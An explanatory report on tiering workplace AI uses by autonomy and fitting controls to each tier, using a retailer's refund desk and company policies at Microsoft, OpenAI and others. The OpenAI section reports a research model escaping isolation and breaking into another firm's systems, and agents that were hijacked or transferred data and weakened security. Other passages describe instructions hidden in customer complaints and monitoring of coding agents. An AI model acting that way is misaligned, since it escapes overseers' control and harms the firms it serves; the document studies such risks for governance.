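# Matching organizational controls to the level of AI autonomy in workplaces

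## What does it mean to match controls to AI autonomy?

Matching controls to AI autonomy means varying the checks a firm places on an AI system according to how much the system may do without a person's decision. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects an error or misuse, such as an approval, a spending limit, a log or a shutdown switch. Autonomy is the freedom the firm has granted the system, which may be much less than the software could handle. Engineers worked on a version of this problem for undersea robots in the 1970s. Ordinary companies began to face it when they connected language models to systems that send messages, change records and move money. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps through such connections.

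A retailer might give its AI more autonomy over refund requests in three stages. In assistive use, the AI drafts, summarizes or advises, and a person does the work or makes the decision. At this stage the retailer's AI only drafts replies, and a clerk reads the customer's message and the draft, decides whether to give a refund, and makes the payment. In reviewed use, the AI prepares a decision or action that takes effect only after a person approves it. The retailer's AI now checks each order against the returns policy and proposes a refund, which is paid when a clerk clicks "approve". In automated use, the AI decides or acts without approval of each case, while people set limits and may monitor it. The retailer's AI then pays refunds itself, and clerks see a weekly report and any cases the AI passes to them.

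Use is reviewed if a refund waits until a clerk approves it, and automated if the refund goes out when the clerk does nothing. A retailer that gives its clerks 24 hours to veto a refund is therefore running automated use, even if the screen looks like an approval queue. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of instructions for developers, describes a software version of reviewed use, in which the model can decide that an action is needed but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it.

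One system can belong to two categories. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of large refunds and payments until the firm has more confidence in the agent. A retailer following that advice might let its agent make refunds and payments under 50 dollars and send larger ones to a clerk.

### The early automation scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator could share control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer. Deep diving was expensive and deadly, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do the work alone, so the remaining option was for a person to supervise a machine that could work by itself for short periods. The paper's ten-level scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that decides, acts and ignores the person. In the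 wording that later writers usually quote, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The line between reviewed and automated use falls between those two levels.

A single scale of autonomy poorly describes a system that gathers information automatically but leaves the choice to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. At the reviewed refund desk, the software reads the order, compares it with the policy and picks an amount, but does not issue the refund. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do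 as well as replacing some of it. At the refund desk, for example, the clerk's job is to approve proposed refunds all day instead of deciding them.

Current level schemes for AI agents descend from this work, as Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, acknowledge.

### Autonomy, capability, reach and harm

People often use "autonomous" loosely to mean clever, connected to many other systems, or dangerous. These four properties don't always occur together, and a firm that confuses them will put its controls in the wrong place.

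*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which is what a system is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The retailer could run all three versions of its refund desk on the same model. There is some evidence from real use that autonomy doesn't depend on capability alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding tool, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it rose smoothly through the release of new models. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone had driven the rise, each release should have produced a jump. The tool's user base was growing fast in the same period, which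 makes this inference less certain.

Reach covers the systems, data and actions available to an AI system. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator. It has high autonomy and hardly any reach. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes the opposite, a "supertool" that can update official records or send formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step.

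The harm that one error can do also matters, and it does not necessarily depend on the system's autonomy or reach. Suppose the retailer's drafting assistant, which has almost no autonomy and no access to any system, writes that a recalled space heater does not qualify for return. The clerk sends the reply, and the customer keeps using the heater, which may set the house on fire.

To measure how autonomy and risk vary together, Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 individual actions from its business customers' traffic on two scales from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough, and Anthropic treats them as useful for little beyond comparing actions with each other. Claude had only the immediate context of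 each action. A cluster of autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone executed them. Still, autonomy and risk clearly don't rise and fall together.

### Kinds of control and who operates them

Accountants sort controls by when they act. Preventive controls stop an error before it takes effect. Examples are the clerk's approval and a payment system that rejects any refund above 50 dollars. Detective controls find the error afterwards, for instance through a nightly comparison of refunds paid with parcels returned. Corrective controls repair or contain the damage by cancelling a payment, reopening a case or switching the agent off. A log becomes a detective control only when somebody reads it or software checks it against something else.

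The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose 2013 internal control framework many companies and auditors already use, has applied this vocabulary to AI. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adapts the framework's five components and 17 principles to generative AI and sorts common uses into eight types. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the types are based on what the AI does, such as data extraction, transaction processing and autonomous task execution. They therefore reflect autonomy mainly through the kind of task, rather than on a scale that runs across all tasks. The refund desk processes transactions whether or not a clerk approves each one, so its type would stay the same even if its level of autonomy changed.

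In a large firm, three groups usually share the work. The business unit, here customer service, operates the controls day to day. Its clerks approve refunds and answer alerts, and its manager can switch the agent off. The risk function sets, or at least challenges, the unit's limits and checks that the unit keeps to them. Internal audit, which is independent of both, later tests whether the controls existed and worked. Firms that use AI tend to add a committee. *What to know about COSO AI guidance*, from Becker, a company that trains accountants, describes one that brings together legal, compliance, IT, risk and finance staff.

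Higher autonomy shifts work among these groups. While clerks decide refunds, most of the control depends on their judgment, and the auditor can ask them why they approved a case. Once the agent pays refunds itself, much of the control depends on software settings that an engineer may have chosen. The risk function has to examine those settings before launch because nobody will review each case afterwards.

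### The case for matching

Requiring a person to approve each action is both a preventive and a detective control. A clerk who reviews each proposed refund can stop a mistake before any money moves. The clerk can also notice recurring errors, and most clerks will report the problem after rejecting ten proposals to refund non-refundable gift cards.

Safin and Balta base their design scheme for regulated settings on the idea that people have less chance to correct an AI agent when it does more alone, so the firm has to limit the agent to what it handles reliably. Feng and colleagues add that simple errors can compound over several steps when no user intervenes. An agent may also repeat the same error quickly. If it misreads one clause of a returns policy, it may do so in every case where the clause applies, as fast as the requests come in.

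A rough formula makes the trade visible. The money lost before someone stops a fault is about

loss = n × T × e × h × (1 − r) × (1 − b)

where n is the number of refunds per day, T the days until someone notices and stops the fault, e the share of proposed refunds that are wrong, h the average overpayment, r the share of wrong refunds that reviewers block, and b the share of lost money that the firm gets back.

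Suppose (these figures are invented) that a fault makes 2% of the agent's 1,000 daily refunds wrong by 40 dollars each, and that the retailer recovers none of the money. If the fault lasts five days, the agent proposes 100 wrong refunds. Clerks who block 80% of them let 20 through, and the retailer loses 800 dollars. Without the clerks, it loses 4,000 dollars. If the fault also lasts ten days, because no clerk is there to complain about gift cards, the retailer loses 8,000 dollars.

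To get back to 800, the retailer has to reduce some other term. A cap that halves the average overpayment to 20 dollars and an alert that ends the fault after two days would together bring the figure to exactly 800. Recovering some of the money would also help. Limits, monitoring and reversal therefore have to replace approval.

Safin and Balta offer several ways of building such substitutes. With "tool fencing", the payment tool rejects any amount above the limit, even if the model submits one. "Write staging" holds an action in a provisional state, so a refund might stay pending overnight and could be cancelled at no cost during that time. Staging is particularly important for refunds because Safin and Balta class payments as costly to undo, and a retailer probably can't rely on recovering money from customers. With "escalation", the agent stops and hands a case to a person when it has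 low confidence or the case falls outside its remit.

Safin and Balta describe one public-sector deployment in which designers made this exchange. The agent sorted incoming documents and emailed each to the responsible office. The designers considered having an expert approve every dispatch, but dropped that step as the classifier's accuracy improved. Instead, they sent low-confidence items to an expert and blocked the agent from writing to anything outside the sorting workflow. The office workers who received the emails provided a further check, since they could spot misdirected items. The case illustrates the reasoning well, but it is thin evidence that the exchange keeps losses down, and Safin and Balta leave empirical testing of their scheme to future work.

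The argument also assumes, though people seldom say so, that the firm is no more willing to lose money after automating than before. That may be false, since the retailer saves the clerks' wages and might reasonably accept some extra loss in return. It is less justified in accepting losses on behalf of customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and the formula omits those losses.

Two of the terms, r and e, need to be treated with caution. The first is the share of errors that reviewers block. If clerks approve almost everything without reading it, as they sometimes do, r is close to zero, and the retailer's process was already effectively automated despite the clerks' sign-off. The second, e, is the model's error rate. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and Safin and Balta accept that a task needing approval under a weak model may be safe to automate under a stronger one. But the firm has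 to know the error rate, which it had been able to track through the clerks' rejections. A retailer that stops reviewing every case should keep reviewing a random sample, or it will lose track of the error rate that justified the change.

The retailer could avoid all of this by keeping every approval, but approvals take time and the retailer must pay the people who give them. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, though a low r would support it.

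### Whether harm matters more than autonomy

Many engineers would base controls on the action being taken and hardly mention autonomy. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests a baseline in which read-only operations run without human approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and outside communications need stricter approval. OpenAI similarly advises developers to rate each tool by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. On this view, a firm works out how bad an error would be and uses that to decide how much autonomy to grant.

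A firm that ranked its AI uses by autonomy alone would put heavy controls on the background calculator and few on the letter about the space heater. Feng and colleagues concede that, within their own levels, an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky poses similar risks to one that needs none. Parasuraman and colleagues had already included the consequences of a wrong decision in their criteria for how far to automate, although they ranked them below the effects on human performance.

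The formula multiplies harm by autonomy. When the average loss h is close to zero, reviewing the cases makes little difference, and the objection holds fully. When h is large, the loss depends heavily on whether someone checks for errors before they take effect. European law reflects both considerations. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A refund desk would not normally count as high-risk.

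The objection still leaves a narrower claim, that the level of autonomy affects which kind of control is needed. The retailer's reviewed and automated desks use the same model on the same day, with the same access to payments and the same refunds in the queue, so capability, reach and the harm of a single error are identical. At the reviewed desk, the retailer needs clerks with enough time and information to refuse a refund. At the automated desk, it needs a cap that the payment system enforces, an alert that someone answers, and a way to stop payments quickly. The retailer can decide how strong its protection should be by rating the harm of a wrong refund, but that rating would be the same at both desks.

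## How do firms decide which tier an AI use belongs in?

A tier is a class of AI uses that must all meet the same set of controls. Someone at the firm answers questions about a use, usually before launch, and a rule assigns it to a tier based on the answers. Depending on the scheme, the questions cover the role a person plays, the damage an error could do, or both.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software agents for office work, sorted its own staff's IT tickets into three tiers, giving the agent less autonomy where the risk was higher. Its account is a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles the first tier, which covers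 60% of tickets and includes password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which are changes such as production deployments.

### Levels based on the person's role

The simplest scale comes from the research and advisory company Gartner (2026). At level 1, an agent can only read data, and only the person who asked sees the output. At level 2, it drafts or recommends, and people carry out every action themselves. At level 3, it can write data, send messages or change settings, but only after a person approves each action. At level 4, it acts within set limits while people look at exceptions, logs and overall results. Levels 1 and 2 correspond to assistive use, level 3 to reviewed use and level 4 to automated use.

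Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. An operator (L1) plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (L2) shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant (L3) gives preferences and feedback while the agent does most of the work. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer (L5) can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

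One proposed test, called assisted evaluation, assigns a level based on the kind of help an agent needs. The tester picks a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it is L5. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches the pass mark. The test should detect an approval step built into the agent, because the agent would stall there in the first round. It would miss an approval that exists only in the staff handbook, because the software would not stop for it.

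### Levels based on what the firm permits

At the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade each system twice. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. The second grade, the Allowed Autonomy Level, records what the firm lets the system do:

- A1: a person calls the agent for each small task.
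- A2: the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent acts under supervision.
- A4: people set the goal and the limits but approve no individual step.
- A5: people set only the policy.

A system's capability sets the highest level it can be assigned, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then use the company's existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they move down a level and assess the risk again. A system that is still too risky at A1 goes back for redesign.

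Zheng and colleagues give two deployed examples, both held one level below their ceiling. An agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data is rated C4 but runs at A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other systems' data. An assistant for engineers who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year is rated C3 but only advises (A2), partly because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well.

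### Scores and risk factors

The TrustX ARC method of Liu and colleagues calculates a risk tier from an assessor's ratings. The assessor scores the system 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, the number of systems it can reach, how many people an error could affect, reversibility and data sensitivity. The assessor also assigns it one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. Any score of 3, or a rating of L5, makes the system High risk. It is Medium if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5, and Low if every score is 1.

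The average that Liu and colleagues use to separate Low from Medium is redundant, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes a system Medium. The highest score therefore determines the tier in nearly every case. This stops eleven low scores from masking a high one, which is the stated aim, but it also leaves the bottom tier almost empty. Of the seven typical systems they score, none is Low. Four are High and three are Medium, including even a tool that completes lines of code as a programmer types.

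Singapore's framework has no numbered tiers. In the January 2026 version, IMDA separated an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it can decide when and how to act). Action-space is close to what this report calls reach. Autonomy depends partly on instructions, since an agent that must follow a fixed procedure decides less than one told to use its judgment. It also depends on human involvement, which IMDA divides into four degrees adapted from Feng and colleagues.

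The firm then weighs the factors that affect a risk's impact and those that affect its likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data, and whether its actions can be reversed. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. In May 2026, IMDA added the complexity of the whole system and whether an outside party runs the agent. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so the firm has to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance and a living document.

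### The refund desk under each scheme

The retailer's three refund desks are easy to place on Gartner's scale. The AI that drafts replies is level 2, the one that waits for a clerk's approval is level 3, and the one that pays refunds itself is level 4.

Under the ExxonMobil scheme, the retailer first rates the agent's capability. The agent reads a message, looks up an order and calls a payment tool to complete a task that people have defined. That fits C3, so the highest level it can run at is A3. It runs at A2 if the retailer lets it only draft, and at A3 if clerks approve each refund. It may stay at A3 without the clerks, because A3 also allows actions without approval if someone can reverse them or the firm can limit the harm. Holding each refund overnight would probably qualify. Paying refunds immediately with no such safeguard would require A4, which the scheme does not allow for a C3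 agent.

Under ARC, an assessor would probably give the drafting desk a 2 for data sensitivity, because customer records are confidential, and no score above that, which makes the desk Medium. The reviewed desk still scores 1 for autonomy, because a person approves every action, but its agent can trigger payments. Under the rubric, "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3, which alone would make the desk High. But Liu and colleagues give their sample transaction agent a 1 on that dimension, the score for systems that only read or advise, and it comes out Medium. Two careful assessors could therefore put the same desk in different tiers. If the 3 is correct, removing the clerks would not change the tier, because the desk was already High.

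IMDA's four degrees fit the example closely. At the drafting desk, the agent proposes and a person operates, which is the first degree. If the agent needs approval before every payment, the agent and a human are collaborating, which is the second. If it needs approval only for payments above a set amount, such as 50 dollars, it falls in the third degree, and if it needs no approval, it falls in the fourth. The agent's action-space changes only once, when it gains access to the payment tool.

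The five user roles are harder to apply. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. At a refund desk, that could be the customer, who can't reasonably approve their own refund. Even if the clerk is the user, the reviewed desk fits two levels. It fits L1 because approval before every action is a listed control for that level, but it also seems to fit L4 because the agent does all the work and stops only for sign-off. The automated desk is also L4 as long as the agent passes difficult cases to a clerk.

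The table adds two more proposals, *CAGE-1* (2026) and *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), each with five levels numbered from zero.

| Scheme | AI drafts, clerk pays | Clerk approves each refund | AI pays by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A3 | A3 with safeguards, otherwise A4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Medium | Medium or High | High, or Medium on the sample profile |
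| IMDA | Human operates | Human and agent collaborate | Human approves large refunds, or only observes |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L1 or L4 | L4, or L5 if clerks can only watch |
| *CAGE-1* | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 or 4 |
| *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* | L1 | L2 | L3 for small refunds |

No scheme ranks the drafting desk above the other two. The schemes disagree about the step from reviewed to automated use, which calls for different controls. Three of them can give the reviewed and automated desks the same level, so a retailer using one of those would need a separate rule to trigger the change of controls. The same level number can also mean different things in different schemes. A level 3 agent waits for approval on Gartner's ladder but acts without it under *CAGE-1*, so a policy that uses "level 3" without naming the scheme is dangerous.

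### A CV-ranking tool and a spam filter

Suppose the retailer receives 400 applications for a manager's job and has an AI rank them. The tool doesn't change anything or contact anyone, so it is level 2 on Gartner's ladder, although Gartner warns that such advice can sway the people who receive it. ExxonMobil would probably classify it as A2. Reviewers there could move it down to A1 if they found the risk too high, but that would do little to reduce the risk because the tool already has hardly any autonomy.

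ARC gives the more cautious answer. Its sample profile for decision-support systems averages only 1.42, but the tier is High because the profile includes a 3 for data sensitivity, as some of these systems handle regulated data. High is the right tier, but partly for the wrong reason, because none of the twelve dimensions measures how much the decision matters to the person it affects. If the retailer removed the regulated data from the CVs, the score could fall even though the applicants would have just as much at stake. IMDA's first impact factor, the tolerance for error in the particular use, addresses this directly. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose account IMDA published, treats hiring as high-impact and leaves shortlisting and final selection to people.

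The tool may also have more autonomy than it appears to. If the recruiter reads only the top 30 CVs, the ranking has rejected the other 370 applicants without anyone looking at them. A refund desk is automated if the money goes out when the clerk does nothing, and by the same test these rejections are automated. The tool's autonomy therefore depends on how far down the list recruiters read, which an assessor can't learn from the software.

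A spam filter acts on every message without approval, but its mistakes usually mean only that someone has to look in the junk folder. Gartner's ladder would put it at level 4, alongside agents that move money, where Gartner wants the most rigorous governance. An ARC assessor would have to give it a 3 for autonomy, which makes it High risk and in principle a candidate for outside validation. The ExxonMobil scheme would instead give the filter too little autonomy. It classes a simple pattern-recognition model as C1, which limits it to A1, where a person must start each task, and that would make a spam filter useless. Zheng and colleagues do write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of autonomy limits doesn't allow for this exception.

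IMDA's factors handle a spam filter best because they cover its small range of actions, easy reversal and low potential for harm as well as its high autonomy. Most of these schemes are meant for AI agents, and few people would call a spam filter an agent, but a firm that wants a single register of all its AI still has to assign the filter a tier.

Gartner published its levels with a claim that uniform governance of AI agents leads to failure. It argues that firms applying the same controls to every agent either restrict simple ones too much, which slows delivery and encourages staff to build their own without approval, or restrict autonomous ones too little. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. This is an analyst's opinion. The press release gives no data or method for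 the forecast, and Gartner sells advice to the companies it is warning. Both kinds of failure are still plausible. A firm that followed Gartner's levels and applied level 4 controls to its spam filter would be restricting a simple tool too much.

### How a classification goes wrong

A correct tier can become wrong when autonomy grows after approval. The retailer might raise its refund cap from 50 dollars to 200 after a good month, and later to 500. The model and purpose are the same, so nobody thinks to fill in the form again. Software can also remove the need for repeated approval. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a developer's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. The first run is reviewed use, and later runs are automated unless the system flags the command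 as suspicious and requires approval again.

Liu and colleagues concede that their score is a snapshot and recommend reassessing the system when its capabilities, tools or setting change. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would become invalid when the agent's tools or environment changed. IMDA suggests a light review for a reworded prompt and possibly a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. All three approaches depend on somebody noticing the change. The retailer could make its payment system reject a higher refund cap until the risk team has reclassified the desk.

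A system of linked agents can belong in a higher tier than any of its agents does alone. One of the retailer's agents might summarize the customer's complaint, a second mark the case as eligible or not, and a third pay whatever is marked eligible. The first two only read and advise, and the third follows a fixed rule, but together they pay out money based on what the customer wrote. A customer who hides instructions to the AI in the complaint may be able to steer the whole chain. ARC gives a multi-agent system the highest tier among its members, so three Medium agents make a Medium system. Zheng and colleagues rate the system as a whole. In their data-repair system, each agent is C3, but the combination is C4 because it can plan and carry out a repair from a general request. Their rule is better for the refund chain, but it may miss agents that work against each other. In IMDA's example,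 a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger ones.

A vendor's update can change which tier a product belongs in without anyone at the firm making a decision. The retailer may have classified its helpdesk software years ago, before an update added an agent that answers customers by itself. ARC is meant for systems that a firm builds internally, and Liu and colleagues leave procurement to future work. Buyers may also lack the facts they need to score a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 13 of them for business workflows, and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. By default, the drugmaker MSD confines agents embedded in a vendor's software to that vendor's own platform, which limits their reach even when MSD knows little about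 how they behave.

The people who fill in the forms often want the project to go ahead. Under ARC, changing one answer from 3 to 2 can move a system from High to Medium and spare its team the strictest controls. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026), a paper on self-assessment in security compliance, draws on older research to predict that people will give overly favorable answers when doing so reduces their own workload. The same research suggests that people least able to judge a control are also least aware of what they have missed. This evidence comes from security and survey research rather than AI tiering, but the incentive is the same.

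Honest staff can also rate a use incorrectly. Dayos rates password resets and access requests as low in severity and fully reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the first request came from an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor did with the account in the meantime. Someone outside the project should therefore check the answers on the form, and can compare some of them with records. For example, the payment system's list of permissions shows whether an agent can issue refunds.

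### Which schemes firms are known to use

ExxonMobil is the best-documented case, though its autonomy levels are new. The wider review process, which includes questionnaires, trained risk advisors and a dashboard, had been running for two years when Zheng and colleagues added the levels. They report only the two deployed systems and leave for later work whether different teams assign levels consistently.

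MSD, which has 75,000 employees, told IMDA that it sorts agents into five levels of agency, using factors such as their permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at the highest go to the company's technology architects. MSD was still building the software to enforce its policies at the highest levels, and planned to finish it before allowing agents at those levels.

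Other firms in IMDA's collection sort AI uses by factors besides autonomy. Dayos starts with the consequences of an error. Tencent starts with the type of action, so reading a file, for example, needs no approval. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company with 26 agents working inside the business, pays most attention to who can talk to the agent. Its first public-facing agent only answers questions, but the company restricted its memory and has employees vet incoming messages because strangers might try to manipulate it. These accounts come from the companies themselves, some of which sell AI products, so they are better evidence that the schemes exist than that staff apply them consistently.

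Feng and colleagues' levels have spread mainly among framework writers. Liu and colleagues, IMDA, and Safin and Balta all adapted them, and Staufer and colleagues used L2 as the minimum for including an agent in their index. None of these works names a company that assigns tiers by the five roles. ARC, *CAGE-1* and *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* are proposals, and Liu and colleagues' scores describe typical systems rather than real ones. Gartner's release recommends its four levels but names no firm that uses them.

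## What do company policies require at each tier?

Assigning an AI use to a tier has no effect until a policy specifies who must approve it, what staff may not do with it, and who monitors it after launch. Microsoft and OpenAI, which both sell AI, have written and published their own accounts of such rules for the AI their employees use.

### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rewritten Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI. For the first time, the Standard has a Deployer Chapter, which applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application for its employees or on its websites. A separate Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including products its staff use.

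Under the Deployer Chapter, a team first checks whether its plan counts as a Restricted Use or a Sensitive Use. Restricted Uses cannot go ahead. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines them and periodically updates the definitions, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which AI developers describe how they manage risk. Sensitive Uses go to a review that determines whether the team must take extra steps.

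Microsoft considers a use sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Its examples are a system that prioritizes access to healthcare, a safety alert system in a factory, and image recognition in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

None of these criteria mentions autonomy, but in practice it has also become a reason for review. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Microsoft supported more than 450 such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 30% involved agents, software that operates a computer, or autonomy in office work. The new Standard also adds requirements for agentic AI on top of the core ones.

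Employees who submit a generative AI product answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to pick the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step, which is sensible because teams can save themselves work by giving convenient answers. The Office of Responsible AI advises on the sensitive cases. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the program. In describing the reviews, Microsoft does not say who signs the final approval or how many projects it turned down.

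Before an outside application goes live, the team enters its intended uses, setting and known limitations in an internal registry. The team also records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. The people who supervise the application get training and a way to override or halt it. After launch, the team monitors logs, usage data and user feedback, and keeps an incident response plan.

Microsoft's case studies show how these duties vary by type of use. The cases involve Microsoft's own products, so the Developer Chapter governs them, but the company presents them as consistent with how it treats outside software.

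In human resources, Copilot is an assistive tool that summarizes employees' cases and drafts replies. HR advisors review and finish the replies, and Microsoft restricts access to the underlying data. Another assistive tool, the Licensing Navigator, answers more than 1,000 questions a week from employees about license terms. Its team chose the documents it may use, and each answer links to the relevant clause so the employee can check it.

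Software engineering is closer to reviewed use. GitHub Copilot can change several files, run tests and propose a fix, but engineers normally examine a change before it joins the main version of the code. Microsoft tried the tool with a few teams before releasing it more widely, and it limits which AI models may work on more sensitive code. But it also lists "automated checks with human escalation" as a form of oversight. A change that passes those checks without anyone reading it would be automated use.

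The Ask Microsoft web agent is clearly automated, since it answers customers' questions about products, prices and licenses without an employee approving each answer. Its team rolls out changes in stages and can pause or reverse them. Engineers watch dashboards for errors and complaints, and the team halts any deployment that fails automated tests of whether answers are safe and match their sources. Customers can also ask to talk to a person.

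Staged release and rollback matter so much for a web agent that discusses prices because it works autonomously, so nobody can stop a bad answer before the customer reads it. The sensitivity of HR records could explain why a person finishes the HR replies, but it doesn't explain the web agent's controls.

### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

OpenAI varies its controls by how close a model is to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the rules in detail. OpenAI had tightened them after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

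An OpenAI model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. If the evidence for safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection. It relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's own behavior to prevent harm. Once employees start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, so the model has to pass tests of its behavior and of how easily the company can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

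Employees who use Codex must in principle also use Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. Codex works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can do little damage, and needs permission for actions outside it. OpenAI describes three settings: a person gives permission, an automatic reviewer gives it, or Codex has full access. The first is reviewed use and the other two are automated use, although Auto-Review still provides a check.

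Auto-Review rarely stops an action. In internal use, it approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, and 99.93% of all Codex's actions went ahead. These rates imply that, out of 10,000 actions, Auto-Review would examine about 780 and refuse 7. An engineer who had to approve all 780 by hand might well stop reading them.

OpenAI also tested Auto-Review on synthetic cases, because a high approval rate does not show that the approved actions were safe. Auto-Review refused 99.3% of the actions in which hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. It refused 90.3% of those in which the agent was overeager rather than hijacked, for example by transferring data it shouldn't have, weakening security or doing something irreversible.

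To catch what other controls miss, OpenAI monitors all internal use in which a model can operate tools, as 日本時事新聞 reports. It also automatically reviews every proposed code change. In March 2026 the trade publication IT Brief UK reported that a monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which safety and security teams reviewed. OpenAI's own testers had provoked many of these, and no real conversation reached the most severe level. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the monitor also catches problems that employees don't notice.

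OpenAI also paused its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The model was in limited internal use when the company saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests from those failures, adding a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and giving users more visibility and control.

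When this monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief UK. The user probably understands the task best, but also has the strongest wish to see it finished. A firm copying this arrangement might send the more serious pauses to someone else, as OpenAI did with the moderate alerts from its coding agents.

When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates, even if the failure caused no harm. Any employee can propose that the company publish the incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

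### Controls by kind of use

The table groups controls from these documents, and from some described in earlier sections, by kind of use. "Policy" means a named company reports applying the control to AI it uses itself. "Guidance" means advice to other firms, or a feature of a product sold to them. A dash means neither. Placement in the three columns depends on how each system works, because the companies don't divide their rules this way.

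| Control | Assistive use | Reviewed use | Automated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools and data | Policy: Microsoft blocks Restricted Uses | Policy: Microsoft limits which models may work on sensitive code | Policy: MSD by default keeps vendors' agents on the vendor's own platform |
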